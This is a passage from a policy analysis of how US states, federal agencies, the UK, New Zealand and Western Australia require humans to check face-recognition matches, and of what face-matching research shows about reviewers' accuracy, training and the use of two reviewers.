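Maryland requires a person who has completed the state's training to independently verify a result before anyone uses it "for any purpose in relation to a criminal investigation". Washington left open when the review must happen. Maryland's rule covers even very early steps, such as a detective looking up a matched person's address or social media accounts, because that already counts as using the result. Maryland also bans live face recognition in criminal investigations, so the reviewer never has to rush a check because a suspect is walking away from a camera.

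The statute does not define "independently". The word could mean that the verifier must compare the faces instead of relying on the similarity score, that the verifier must be someone other than the person who ran the search, or that the verifier must have no role in the investigation. It must require at least the first, since a person who simply accepts the score has verified nothing. The other two readings are plausible, but the legislature did not write "another individual", which would have been an easy way to require a second person. A cautious force would give the task to a trained examiner who did not run the search and does not know the case.

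The statute took effect on 1 October 2024, but the state's public safety department had until 30 June 2026 to develop the training it requires for verifiers. On a strict reading, nobody could qualify as a verifier until the training existed, so police could not use any result before then. The legislature probably did not intend a pause of up to 21 months, and a court might have accepted other training for that period. Officers authorised to use the technology must now repeat the training every year. The department had to look into proficiency tests while designing the training, but the statute does not require verifiers to pass one.

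The other two requirements concern evidence. First, a match may not be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification. Second, police may use a match to establish either only if they also have "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification". The second rule is stricter. If a detective finds in a police file that the suspect once lived near the crime scene and adds this to the warrant application, the match is no longer the only evidence, but the second rule is still not met because the old address does not establish probable cause.

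It is unclear how much the additional evidence must prove. Read literally, the sentence requires that evidence to establish probable cause without the match, so police could use the match as a lead but not to support a warrant application. On a looser reading, the match and the other evidence may establish probable cause together. The grammar favours the literal reading, because "evidence" is the subject of "establishing". But the same sentence describes police as "using" face recognition to establish probable cause, which would be odd if the match never counted. Until a court decides, a careful officer would apply for a warrant only if the application would succeed without the match.

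Maryland also lets police search only when investigating crimes listed in the statute. Most are serious, such as violent crimes, human trafficking and child abuse, and a general category covers substantial and ongoing threats to public safety. An ordinary shoplifting case does not qualify. Police may not search with a sketch, and they may not tell a witness before a lineup that software picked out the suspect. These restrictions do not apply to identifying missing, dead or incapacitated people, so police may skip the check by a trained person when identifying a hospital patient who cannot give a name.

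The State Police also had to write a model policy, and Government Technology reported that some advocates hoped it would restrict the technology further. Maryland's statute allows police to use face recognition only in accordance with that policy, so the policy could add requirements the statute leaves out, such as a second reviewer or a method of comparison.

### Utah requires two people to agree

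Utah's rule comes closest to the EU's two-person verification and is in some respects better drafted. Under the Utah Code's *Government use of facial recognition system with image database* (2021), police send a written request to the government body that keeps the photographs, such as the one that issues driving licences. For a criminal investigation, they must name the specific crime and give facts showing a fair probability that the person in the image is connected with it. A trained employee of that body runs the search. If the software reports a possible match, the employee makes "an independent visual comparison" to decide whether the match is probable.

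If the employee thinks so, they must ask another trained employee, or their own supervisor, for a second opinion. The police receive the match only if this person agrees. If the two disagree, the body tells the police that the search returned no results.

If reviewers disagree, a manager could try a third under Article 14(5), but in Utah the disagreement ends the matter and the detective never learns there was a candidate. Utah's reviewers normally work for a different agency from the investigators, so they have less reason to want an arrest. Utah's statute is also clear that "independent" describes the comparison, while Maryland's is not.

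The second opinion is weaker than the first because the second person gets the case only after a colleague has found a probable match, and so knows the colleague's answer before looking. The Utah Code (2025) requires the other trained employee to have training in comparing and identifying faces and in implicit bias, but does not expressly require the supervisor to have either. It also does not define "probable match", so one employee might take it to mean more likely than not, while another might want to be nearly certain.

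The more serious limitation is that the rule covers only certain databases. It applies to images that a government body captures in its dealings with people, such as licence photographs, and excludes publicly available information. These steps do not appear to apply if a detective uses a commercial service that searches photographs collected from the open web. This gap is unfortunate because such collections can be very large, which raises the risk of a close look-alike.

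Utah's rule on telling prosecutors about a search appears to contain a drafting mistake. It requires police to disclose in writing the information they received under a paragraph about searches reported as having no results. However, police must also describe how they used the comparison in the investigation, which should cover the relevant matches.

### Virginia's rule has expired

Virginia's law shows why readers need to check a statute's date. Until 1 July 2026, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* required the State Police to adopt a model policy with procedures for a "secondary examiner" to confirm any initial findings generated by the technology. The wording does not make clear whether two people had to review each match. If the software produces the initial findings, the secondary examiner may be the only human who looks at them.

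The same section went further than a sole-basis rule. It barred police from mentioning a match at all in an affidavit for a search or arrest warrant, although a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. The other evidence therefore had to justify the warrant on its own. The strict reading of Maryland's statute would produce the same result, but Virginia's wording was far plainer.

Virginia also required the software to find at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test and to perform about equally well across demographic groups. The 98% figure did not cover false matches, so it gave little protection to people who merely resembled a suspect. The state set no standard for the secondary examiner.

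All of this came from a 2022 act that expired on 1 July 2026, according to the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026). Campus police are now back under an older, stricter rule. The current version of the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* bars them from buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it. City and county police are probably in the same position, because they were under a similar ban before the expired act authorised their use too.

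The State Police may now face fewer restrictions than before. The older ban was written for local and campus forces, so unless another law applies, the secondary examiner and affidavit rules have expired for the State Police and no ban has replaced them. The immediate effect is probably small, since the Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) recorded no searches in 2025, but the force could start searching again at any time.

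### Alabama and Montana

The Code of Alabama's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology Match Results* (2022) bars police from arresting someone or establishing probable cause on a match alone, and requires "other lawfully obtained information and evidence". It has no rules on reviewers and does not require anyone to compare the faces. Unlike Maryland, Alabama does not require the other evidence to be independent of the match. The section also sets no minimum strength for that evidence, so a weak additional fact arguably satisfies the wording, although the ordinary constitutional test for probable cause still applies.

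The Montana Code Annotated's *Meaningful human review* (2023) requires agencies that run face recognition without an outside vendor to adopt a policy on following the developer's guidance and training staff. The training must cover the meaningful human review requirement "to the extent applicable", but the section does not itself create such a requirement. The code's *Definitions* do not explain "meaningful human review", and they exclude law enforcement agencies from the policy requirement. Despite its title, this section does not establish that police matches need human review.

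The Montana Code Annotated has a separate section for police, *Use of facial recognition technology by law enforcement* (2023). It allows them to search when they have probable cause to believe that an unidentified person in an image committed, witnessed or was a victim of a serious crime. This limits which images they may search, but it does not make a match more likely to be right, because a search can return the wrong person even when a clear image plainly shows a robbery.

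### Comparing the states

| Kind of rule | State | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the decision | Washington, Colorado | One trained person who can change the decision | No duty to compare faces |
| Review of the match | Maryland | A trained person independently verifies each result | "Independently" undefined |
| Two people must agree | Utah | A trained employee, then a colleague or supervisor | Government photographs only |
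| Sole-basis | Washington, Colorado, Maryland, Alabama | Something besides the match | Evidence may derive from the match, except in Maryland |
| Independent-evidence | Maryland | Additional, independently obtained evidence | Unclear how much it must prove |
| Expired in July 2026 | Virginia | A secondary examiner; no matches in warrant affidavits | No longer in force |

Suppose a detective has a picture of a man robbing a petrol station and gets a search of the state's driving-licence photographs. One trained examiner compares the top candidate with the picture and confirms the match. The detective puts the candidate's photograph in a lineup, the cashier picks it out, and the detective arrests him.

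In Alabama this probably satisfies the statute, because the cashier's identification is other evidence. It probably also satisfies Washington's, if a trained person had the power to stop the arrest. In Maryland the examiner's comparison may count as verification, but it is doubtful that the lineup counts as independently obtained evidence, since the man was in it only because of the match. In Utah the detective should not have received the man's name, because no second person had agreed with the match. In Virginia a city detective probably had no authority to run the search.

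Legislation in 2025 and 2026 has not consistently tightened review requirements. Virginia's rule lapsed, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Limited Use of Facial Recognition Services by Schools* (2025) changed the exceptions to the state's ban on schools contracting for the technology. A summary from the year a state law passed may be out of date, so the current code is a safer source.

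### What binds federal agencies

These statutes regulate state and local bodies, so federal officers working in Utah do not need a Utah employee to review a match from their own agency before they act on it. The rules for federal agencies have come mostly from internal directives and White House memoranda, which an administration can change without Congress.

The Department of Homeland Security had the clearest rule. Its Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023, covered the whole department, including its immigration agencies. It barred officials from using a match as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement action, and required human face examiners to review possible matches before such action. The department reportedly withdrew these limits in 2025. A lawyer should confirm that the department still applies the directive before citing it as a current duty.

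The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, is broader and less specific. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, operator training, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency that cannot comply is supposed to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

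The memorandum does not require anyone to compare two faces or set a number of reviewers. An agency could appoint a single official to supervise a system and call that human oversight. Agencies can also dispute what counts as a "principal basis", much as they can with "make decisions" in Washington State's law. If officers treat a match as one lead among several, the agency can claim that the match is not a principal basis for its decisions. That claim is much harder to defend when an officer detains somebody in the street within a minute of receiving the match.

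### Face recognition on immigration officers' phones

Immigration officers identify people with a phone application called Mobile Fortify, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using in 2025. An officer photographs a person's face, and the application searches government records and returns a possible identity with immigration information. The same officer receives the result and decides what to do next, so the person who reviews the match can also be the one who makes the arrest.

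Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE had told the committee it treats an apparent match as a definitive determination of a person's status. He said an officer may ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate. If officers work this way, they can rely on a match even when other evidence contradicts it, which is the reverse of Maryland's rule that police need independent evidence before relying on a match.

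A birth certificate can be forged or borrowed, so an officer has some reason not to treat it as conclusive, but the match can also be wrong. If an application searched 10 million photographs with a false match rate of 1 in 10 million per comparison, each search would return about one false match on average. An officer who sees only a name and a status cannot tell how close the second-best candidate was.

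Ordinary arrest law still applies. Under the federal immigration statute, an officer may arrest someone without a warrant only if the officer has reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. Courts generally treat "reason to believe" as probable cause. A detained person can argue that an unchecked match does not amount to probable cause, particularly if the officer refused to look at a passport. But the statute does not require the officer to compare the photographs, call a trained examiner or ask a colleague first.

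## Checking the rules in the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia

The United Kingdom, New Zealand and Western Australia have no statute like Utah's, which specifies who must check a face match before police may receive it. Duties to review a match come from general privacy and equality law, and most of the detail is in policies that police forces and shops write for themselves. Some of these organisations have published figures on what happened to real alerts after people checked them.

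### An officer's check in the Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court over its trial of live face recognition. The force had used the technology about 50 times in 2017 and 2018 and may have scanned some 500,000 faces. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes how the force handled an alert. The system operator, a police officer, compared the camera image with the watchlist photograph. If the operator thought the images showed different people, nothing further happened. Otherwise the operator could notify officers nearby, who might ask to speak to the person and could then use their ordinary powers to search or arrest.

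The High Court dismissed the claim in 2019 and treated the officer's check as an important safeguard. Deka Chambers' *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable South Wales Police* (2020) reports that on appeal the force again argued that human checks were a key "failsafe". Bridges nevertheless won on three of five grounds, which Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) called a narrow victory. The court found that the rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. It had never established whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

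On equality, the police force argued that human review was a failsafe. Two people, including at least one police officer, had to decide to act before anyone was stopped, so a biased alert should do no harm. The court rejected this argument for two reasons (*R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, paragraph 185). First, the equality duty concerns the process a public body must follow, whatever the merits of its eventual decisions. Second, people also make mistakes, especially in identification, which is why judges in criminal trials warn juries about this risk.

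The court's first reason matters in practice because a reviewer sees one pair of photographs at a time, and a single pair cannot show that false alerts fall mostly on one group. Someone has to look at the alerts together to see that pattern. London's Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, eight of them for black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference in error rates, and the result also depends on who was on the watchlist and who walked past the cameras.

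*Bridges* is weak authority for a duty to review matches. The judges described the operator's check as part of how South Wales Police worked. They did not have to decide whether acting on an unchecked alert would be unlawful, and they set no standard for comparing the faces. A lawyer can cite the case to show that human review does not excuse a force from testing its software, but the case does not establish that a brief check by one officer is enough.

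### "Meaningful human involvement" and police guidance

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's rules on automated decisions. The rules for police are in sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 and have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The police rules cover decisions that have an adverse legal or similarly significant adverse effect on someone, which clearly includes an arrest but may not include asking a passer-by for their name.

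Face templates used to identify people are sensitive data. Police may not use such data to make a significant decision by automated means alone unless the person explicitly consents or the law requires or authorises the decision. When an automated decision is allowed, police must normally tell the person about it and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This human check can come after the decision, so it does little for someone already in custody.

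The amendment does not define "meaningful", but it tells the decision-maker to consider how far the decision results from profiling, and it lets ministers specify by regulation which cases count. One person can be enough, whereas the EU's AI Act requires two. An operator who studies both photographs and sometimes rejects an alert is meaningfully involved on any sensible reading. This is less clear for an operator who has confirmed several hundred alerts in a row, although a careful operator would have the same record if every alert were right. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation apply similar wording to companies, so the same question arises when a shop uses a guard instead of a police officer.

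The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, issued more detailed national guidance on live face recognition in 2022. Under this guidance, an operator watches the system and assesses its alerts, while a separate engagement officer in the street decides whether to approach the person. An alert does not oblige that officer to do anything.

The engagement officer has an advantage over the operator because they can see the person's height, build and way of moving, and can see the face directly instead of in a small, blurred image. But the officer usually hears about the person because the operator has confirmed the match. If the officer just goes where the operator sends them, only the operator has compared the faces. A force that wants two real checks should send the watchlist photograph to the officer's phone and require the officer to decide whether the faces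 match before approaching the person.

Guidance does not bind a police force the way a statute does, but under ordinary public law a force needs a good reason to depart from its own published policy. A person stopped in breach of that policy could raise the breach in court.

### What the Police Reform Bill promises

Parliament may soon put more of this into statute. Computer Weekly reported that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, confirmed that the Police Reform Bill would contain a legal framework for face recognition. The framework is meant to clarify "when use of these technologies can be justified" and create a single expert regulator. Neither measure is a rule on human review, so the law could specify which crimes justify a search without specifying who must check the result.

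The government gave more detail on 4 November in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (Home Office, 2026), its response to a consultation that closed in February. It plans "specific powers and obligations" for the bodies it authorises to use the technology, and an independent oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. A duty to check matches could go into the Act itself or into the new body's standards. Standards would be easier to revise as evidence about reviewers improves, but a duty in the Act would be harder for a later government to drop quietly, and a defendant could rely on it without first having to show what legal force a standard has.

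Twelve campaign groups, including Big Brother Watch and Liberty, responded with a joint statement of what they called "minimum, necessary protections". JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity that also signed, had told the Home Office in February that the law should cover every public body engaged in law enforcement, including local authorities, the tax authority and the benefits department. This scope matters for human review because police guidance on operators and engagement officers does not apply to a benefits investigator, who can stop someone's income by acting on a false match.

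The official who oversees police biometrics supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Bill would apply in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses. On human review, lawmakers could usefully specify whether the operator and the officer must each compare the faces, and whether a rejection by either ends the matter. *Bridges* and the 2025 amendment leave both points open.

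### New Zealand's code and the supermarket trial

New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code covers both private and public organisations. The Privacy Commissioner issued it under the Privacy Act, and it took effect in November 2025. Organisations already using biometrics had until August 2026 to comply. Before collecting biometric data, an organisation must be satisfied that doing so is effective and necessary for a lawful purpose, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that the privacy risk is proportionate to the benefit. It must also adopt reasonable safeguards and tell people what it is doing.

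Human oversight is one such safeguard, but the code does not specify the number of reviewers or the method of comparison. What counts as reasonable depends on the use. A shop that ejects people because of an alert should need a more careful check than a gym that uses facial recognition to open its door, since a member the system rejects can go to reception.

The country's best-known example of two-person review predates the code. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket company, tried live face recognition between February and September 2024, and the Commissioner ran an inquiry alongside the trial. The cameras compared shoppers with watchlists of people the stores had previously recorded for harmful behaviour, such as violence. Staff could not add anyone they knew to be under 18 or thought vulnerable, and stores did not share their lists. RNZ (2025) reported from the inquiry that two trained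 staff members verified each alert to ensure that a human decision was part of the process.

The trial took place in 25 stores. The cameras scanned almost 226 million faces, including repeat scans of the same shoppers, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them and did not confirm the other 534, or about 31%, so they were clearly not approving alerts automatically. But an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily a false match, because the picture may have been too poor to judge or the shopper may have left before two people were free to look.

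Even so, staff approached nine shoppers they had mistaken for someone else and asked two of them to leave, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. One woman wrongly made to leave a supermarket in Rotorua took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal in December 2024, arguing that the technology was discriminatory. The company attributed the incident to human error.

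"Human error" could mean several things under a two-person procedure. Both reviewers may have compared the faces properly and been misled by a strong resemblance. One may have skipped the comparison because a colleague had already agreed, or a busy store may have sent someone to approach the person before the second check. Staff may also have confirmed a correct match and then approached the wrong person. Better training in comparing faces would help with the first error but do almost nothing about the others. A company investigating such a case therefore needs to know what each reviewer saw and answered, and when.

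Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster found that Foodstuffs' supermarket trial of facial recognition complied with the Privacy Act. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, he said the trial had effectively reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violent incidents, but that other businesses would have to set up their systems properly to stay within the law. His office still regarded the intrusion on privacy as high. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, privacy consultant Daimhin Warner stresses the office's warning that the result is "not a green light" for other retailers. Mary Sagen argues in a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, that the inquiry's own findings show serious problems with accuracy.

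These positions are compatible because the finding of compliance covered the whole system, and some of its safeguards would reduce errors even if the reviewers caught no mistakes. Separate watchlists for each store, for example, stay short and so produce fewer false matches. A retailer that also used two reviewers but pooled its watchlists nationally would have little reason to expect the same results.

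### Western Australia's nine incorrect alerts

Police in Western Australia ran a live trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. Before the trial began, the Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) required both a trained operator and an engagement officer to review and confirm every alert "before any action is taken". This rule was much like the EU's, but it came from the force's own policy, which the force can change.

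An earlier document, the Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), says that the trial draws mainly on the Metropolitan Police's model. It lists "unlawful engagement due to false alerts" as a possible consequence and human adjudication as one remedy. The training covered privacy, bias, how to judge an alert and how to approach someone lawfully. The force forecast that, with these controls in place, the remaining risk would be low in every category except transparency, but its reviewers had not yet handled a live alert in the trial.

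The results are in the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*:

- Faces scanned: 1,380,882
- Alerts: 292
- Incorrect alerts: 9
- Arrests: 122
- Registered sex offenders identified and spoken to: 146
- People identified for a welfare check: 10

The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, which is nine errors divided by the number of faces scanned. The share of alerts that were wrong is more useful for judging the review. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) puts it at about 3%, using the same totals. That is far lower than the 53% in the invented example of 19 alerts, and suggests that the force's high threshold worked. The same article notes that the police did not say how many of the 122 arrests followed directly from an alert.

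They did not say what happened to the nine people either. Officers were supposed to consider how similar the images were, the similarity score, and factors such as the lighting, and an alert alone was not grounds for an arrest. Officers may have dismissed all nine alerts at the screen, which would be a success for the review. Or they may have stopped nine people and let them go after checking their names, in which case the review caught no errors before the stops.

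Officers quite likely stop people before verification is complete, since the force says that they assessed an alert and then "engaged the individual to verify the alert before taking appropriate action". On this account, speaking to the person is part of the verification, but the equality assessment requires both confirmations before any action. The two are consistent only if a conversation with a police officer is not an "action". Most people who are stopped would probably consider it one, and a stop very likely counts as one under the AI Act. A review rule should state whether officers may approach someone to complete the check.

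The force is now evaluating the trial internally. It said beforehand that its reviews would check for automation bias and over-reliance on the system, and would analyse false alerts by group, so it may yet publish what happened to the nine. The state's information commissioner, whom the police did not invite to formal consultation on the trial, is also asking for information. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *WA police facial recognition* criticises the lack of audited public data from police deployments in general. An internal evaluation would only partly answer that criticism, even if published in full.

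### What the counts can say about reviewers

| Where and when | False matches recorded | Wrongly matched people approached |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, 21 December 2017 | 2 | 1 |
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | 10 | 6 |
| New Zealand supermarkets, 2024 | Unknown; staff did not confirm 534 alerts | 9 |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 9 | Not stated |

The Cardiff figures come from a single day described by the Court of Appeal, when a police van in a shopping street produced ten alerts. The court says officers did not intervene in one of the two false matches, so they presumably did in the other. In London, the BBC reported that police did not stop four of the ten people falsely matched, which leaves six who were stopped, and police arrested none of the ten.

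Officers in London stopped nobody after four of the ten false matches, but this is weak evidence that review catches 40% of them. With only ten cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 74%, at 95% confidence. Officers may also have stopped nobody because the person disappeared into a crowd or every officer was busy, and not because a reviewer rejected the match. The absence of wrongful arrests is good news, but it doesn't show that anyone looked at the photographs before a stop, because an officer can prevent an arrest by asking for identification after a mistaken stop.

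All these figures count only the errors that somebody noticed. Police have a fairly good chance of noticing an error because they normally establish a person's identity before or soon after an arrest. Shops are less likely to notice. If a guard wrongly asks a customer to leave, the customer may go home embarrassed and never complain, and the store's records will then show a correct match. At least nine people were therefore wrongly approached in New Zealand, but nobody can tell from the complaints how many more there were.

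Wrongly rejected matches are even harder to find than wrongly accepted ones, because the wanted person walks on and nobody checks who it was. The alert may be recorded as a false match, which makes the software look less accurate and the reviewer more accurate. The 534 unconfirmed alerts in New Zealand could include many such errors or hardly any.

These operations also had no comparison group whose alerts went unreviewed. In Western Australia, a reviewer who confirmed all 292 alerts without looking would have been right about 283 of them, or 97%. The trial's low error rate is therefore very weak evidence of how well people checked the alerts, though it is good evidence about the software, the threshold and the alert list.

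A police force could learn a good deal about human review without stopping people on unreviewed alerts, which no force should do just to create a comparison group. It could have the operator and the engagement officer each record whether they think the match is correct before anyone approaches the person, and then record who the person turned out to be. It could also assign alerts at random to either one reviewer or two, and compare how many false matches got through. With nine false alerts in five months, a single force would need years to get a clear answer, so several forces would have to pool their results. Laboratory experiments are faster because researchers can show reviewers as many false matches as they like and know the right answer for every pair.

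## Choosing who reviews a match, and how many people

Psychologists have run face-matching experiments for decades, and most people do badly in them, including many who compare faces for a living. So when a law requires a reviewer with "competence" or "training", a job title or certificate may not show that the person can compare faces accurately.

### Experience

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, modelled a test on the fraud checks at the Australian Passport Office. Each screen showed a passport applicant and eight faces from a database of more than a million passport pictures, which commercial software had ranked as most similar. In half of the lists, one of the eight was an older picture of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or answer that it was absent. The share of lists they got right was:

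- 48 students and members of the public: 47.6%
- 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their job: 48.1%
- 7 specialist facial examiners: 69.1%

The officers had between two months and 26 years of service, and the longer-serving ones did no better. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20 to 85%. The examiners missed the applicant's older picture about as often as everyone else but picked a wrong face less often, which is the skill that matters most for a review rule. However, there were only seven examiners.

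Reviewers also make mistakes when they see the person face to face. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photo identity cards. They accepted 14% of the cards that showed somebody else, and their accuracy was again unrelated to experience or training. British police who rely on an officer in the street to catch the control room's mistakes should expect some of the same errors.

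Newer software has probably made the reviewer's task harder than it was in the 2015 passport experiment. White and colleagues attributed the difficulty of their lists partly to the close look-alikes in a huge database, and better software should find even closer ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 software, so the size of the change is unknown.

### Examiners and super-recognisers

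*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) is the largest comparison of different kinds of reviewer. Participants rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 12 of the same person and 8 of different people, on a seven-point scale from "different" to "same". A participant's score is the chance that they rate a randomly chosen same-person pair above a randomly chosen different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

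| Group | People | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Staff trained for quicker comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The differences between the top three groups were not statistically significant, and each group included at least one person who scored below the median student. Four algorithms took the same test. The oldest, from 2015, scored 0.68, the same as the students, and the best one from 2017 scored 0.96.

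The examiners had some advantages besides skill. They could spend three months on the 20 pairs and use their own laboratory tools, while the students did the test in one sitting. Motivation may matter too. *Solving the Border Control Problem* (2016) points out that in an earlier study examiners beat students on all three tests, but did not beat colleagues with no experience of comparing faces on two of the tests.

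Examiners also work more slowly than super-recognisers, according to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023). On a professional proficiency test of 20 pairs, 16 examiners scored 91% and 37 super-recognisers 88%, against 76% for novices, most of whom were London police officers with no background in face comparison. The examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the test, or about 26 minutes a pair, while the super-recognisers spent 1.1 hours. In a separate test, examiners did better than students when they had 30 seconds to look at a pair, but not when they had two seconds. A force that expects an examiner to judge a live alert within seconds may be wasting the examiner's skill.

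Super-recognisers are quick enough for live work, but nearly a third of their errors on the proficiency test were confident judgements that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no errors of that kind. They answered "inconclusive" in 9% of cases, which the super-recognisers almost never did. Towler and colleagues suggest using examiners where an error could change someone's life, and super-recognisers where time is short, since further investigation can often eliminate a false match quickly. The suggestion works well for a detective who can check a name at a desk, but less well for an alert at a railway station, where investigating further may mean stopping the wrong person.

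### Short courses

Most organisations try to make reviewers competent through training courses. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested people before and after four courses that government agencies used, and compared their results with those of people who took unrelated training.

Two one-hour online courses made no measurable difference to the performance of 60 students. A half-day in-person course for 204 staff of an Australian government agency also made no measurable difference, though 93% of the staff believed they had improved. After a three-day course for a British police service, the 32 trainees improved on a standard test with clear photographs, but not on a test built from the kind of images the police work with. On that second test, they scored 72% after the course, compared with 71% for the control group.

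Later findings are similar. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) reports that courses for this kind of work typically last between an hour and five days and that most are not based on research. In May 2026, Carragher and Hancock reviewed the evidence in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* and put the benefit of courses lasting hours or days at around 6% at best, and sometimes at zero.

A course that has no effect on accuracy could therefore satisfy laws such as Washington's and Maryland's, which require training but not a passing test score. Such a course might even do harm if it makes reviewers more confident but no more accurate. It can still teach reviewers things they need to know, such as how a camera lens distorts a face or when the law requires a second opinion. Mentoring looks more promising for improving the comparisons themselves. Towler and colleagues cite a 2015 study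 by Dowsett and Burton, which found that weaker performers did better in later tests after working on comparisons with stronger ones. Examiners, who get years of mentoring and feedback, may owe some of their skill to the same process.

### Testing for competence

An employer can also select people who are already good at the task. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*. They gave 114 students several face tests, and a week later had them review lists of four candidates that software had picked from passport pictures. On average, the students found the right person in 74.5% of the lists that included that person, with a false alarm rate of 20.8%. Students who had scored well above average on the first day found 78.1%, with a false alarm rate of 13.1%.

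Selecting reviewers cut false alarms, the errors a review rule exists to prevent, by more than a third. Balsdon and colleagues call the gain modest because overall accuracy rose by only about seven percentage points.

The best predictor of how well students reviewed lists was their performance on an earlier round of the same task with different faces, which predicted it better than the standard tests did. In *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (2018), only two of seven people with extraordinary ability stood out on both face-matching tests. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* (2025) also finds that scores on different tests are only weakly related, and predicts that training on one such task will improve ability only in very specific ways. A control room should therefore test its reviewers on images like the ones they will see,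 and use software to choose the look-alikes, as *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) did for its false pairs.

The test also has to be long enough to distinguish good reviewers from weak ones. If it contains 50 false matches and allows five mistakes on them, a reviewer who wrongly confirms 30% of false matches would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts, while one who wrongly confirms 5% would pass about 96% of the time. With only ten false matches and one permitted mistake, the weaker reviewer would pass about 15% of the time. The test also needs true matches, because otherwise anyone could pass by rejecting everything. A statute that defined competence as a minimum score on such a test would require much more than any of the laws described so far.

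### Averaging two answers, or requiring two confirmations

Research on groups mostly supports using a second reviewer, but it usually combines the two answers differently from the law. White, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, asked 30 students to rate the similarity of the faces in 168 pairs, then averaged the ratings of two students at a time. The averages separated same-person from different-person pairs better than one student's ratings did, scoring 0.95 instead of 0.91. On a harder set of pairs, where people rated the likelihood that two pictures showed the same person, averaging raised the score from 0.81 to 0.88. The participants never spoke to each other, so the gain came entirely from averaging their ratings.

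Averaging works because people make different mistakes. If one person is fooled by a similar beard and rates a pair 5 out of 7, while another notices that the ears differ and rates it 1, the average of 3 correctly suggests two different people. Averaging also helps professionals. In the study by Phillips and colleagues, the averaged ratings of two staff trained for quicker comparisons had a median score of 0.93, the same as a single examiner's. But averaging cannot fully make up for a lack of skill, since even ten students together reached only 0.88.

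Yes-or-no answers don't record how sure each person was. In another experiment, White and colleagues combined the yes-or-no answers of 300 people by vote and counted a split as "same person". Groups of two did worse than individuals on pairs that showed different people, because one mistaken "same" made the group's answer wrong.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act treats a split the other way, since both people must confirm the match. White and colleagues did not test that rule, but it can only reduce the number of false matches that get through and increase the number of true matches that reviewers reject. Averaging two people's ratings improved accuracy on both kinds of pair in the first experiment by Carragher and Hancock, which had 113 people and 80 pairs. Accuracy rose from 85.0 to 89.9% on same-person pairs, but only from 78.7 to 80.0% on different-person pairs. The gain on different-person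 pairs is probably slightly understated, because the second person's answers came from a repeat of the test, when participants had become more inclined to answer "same".

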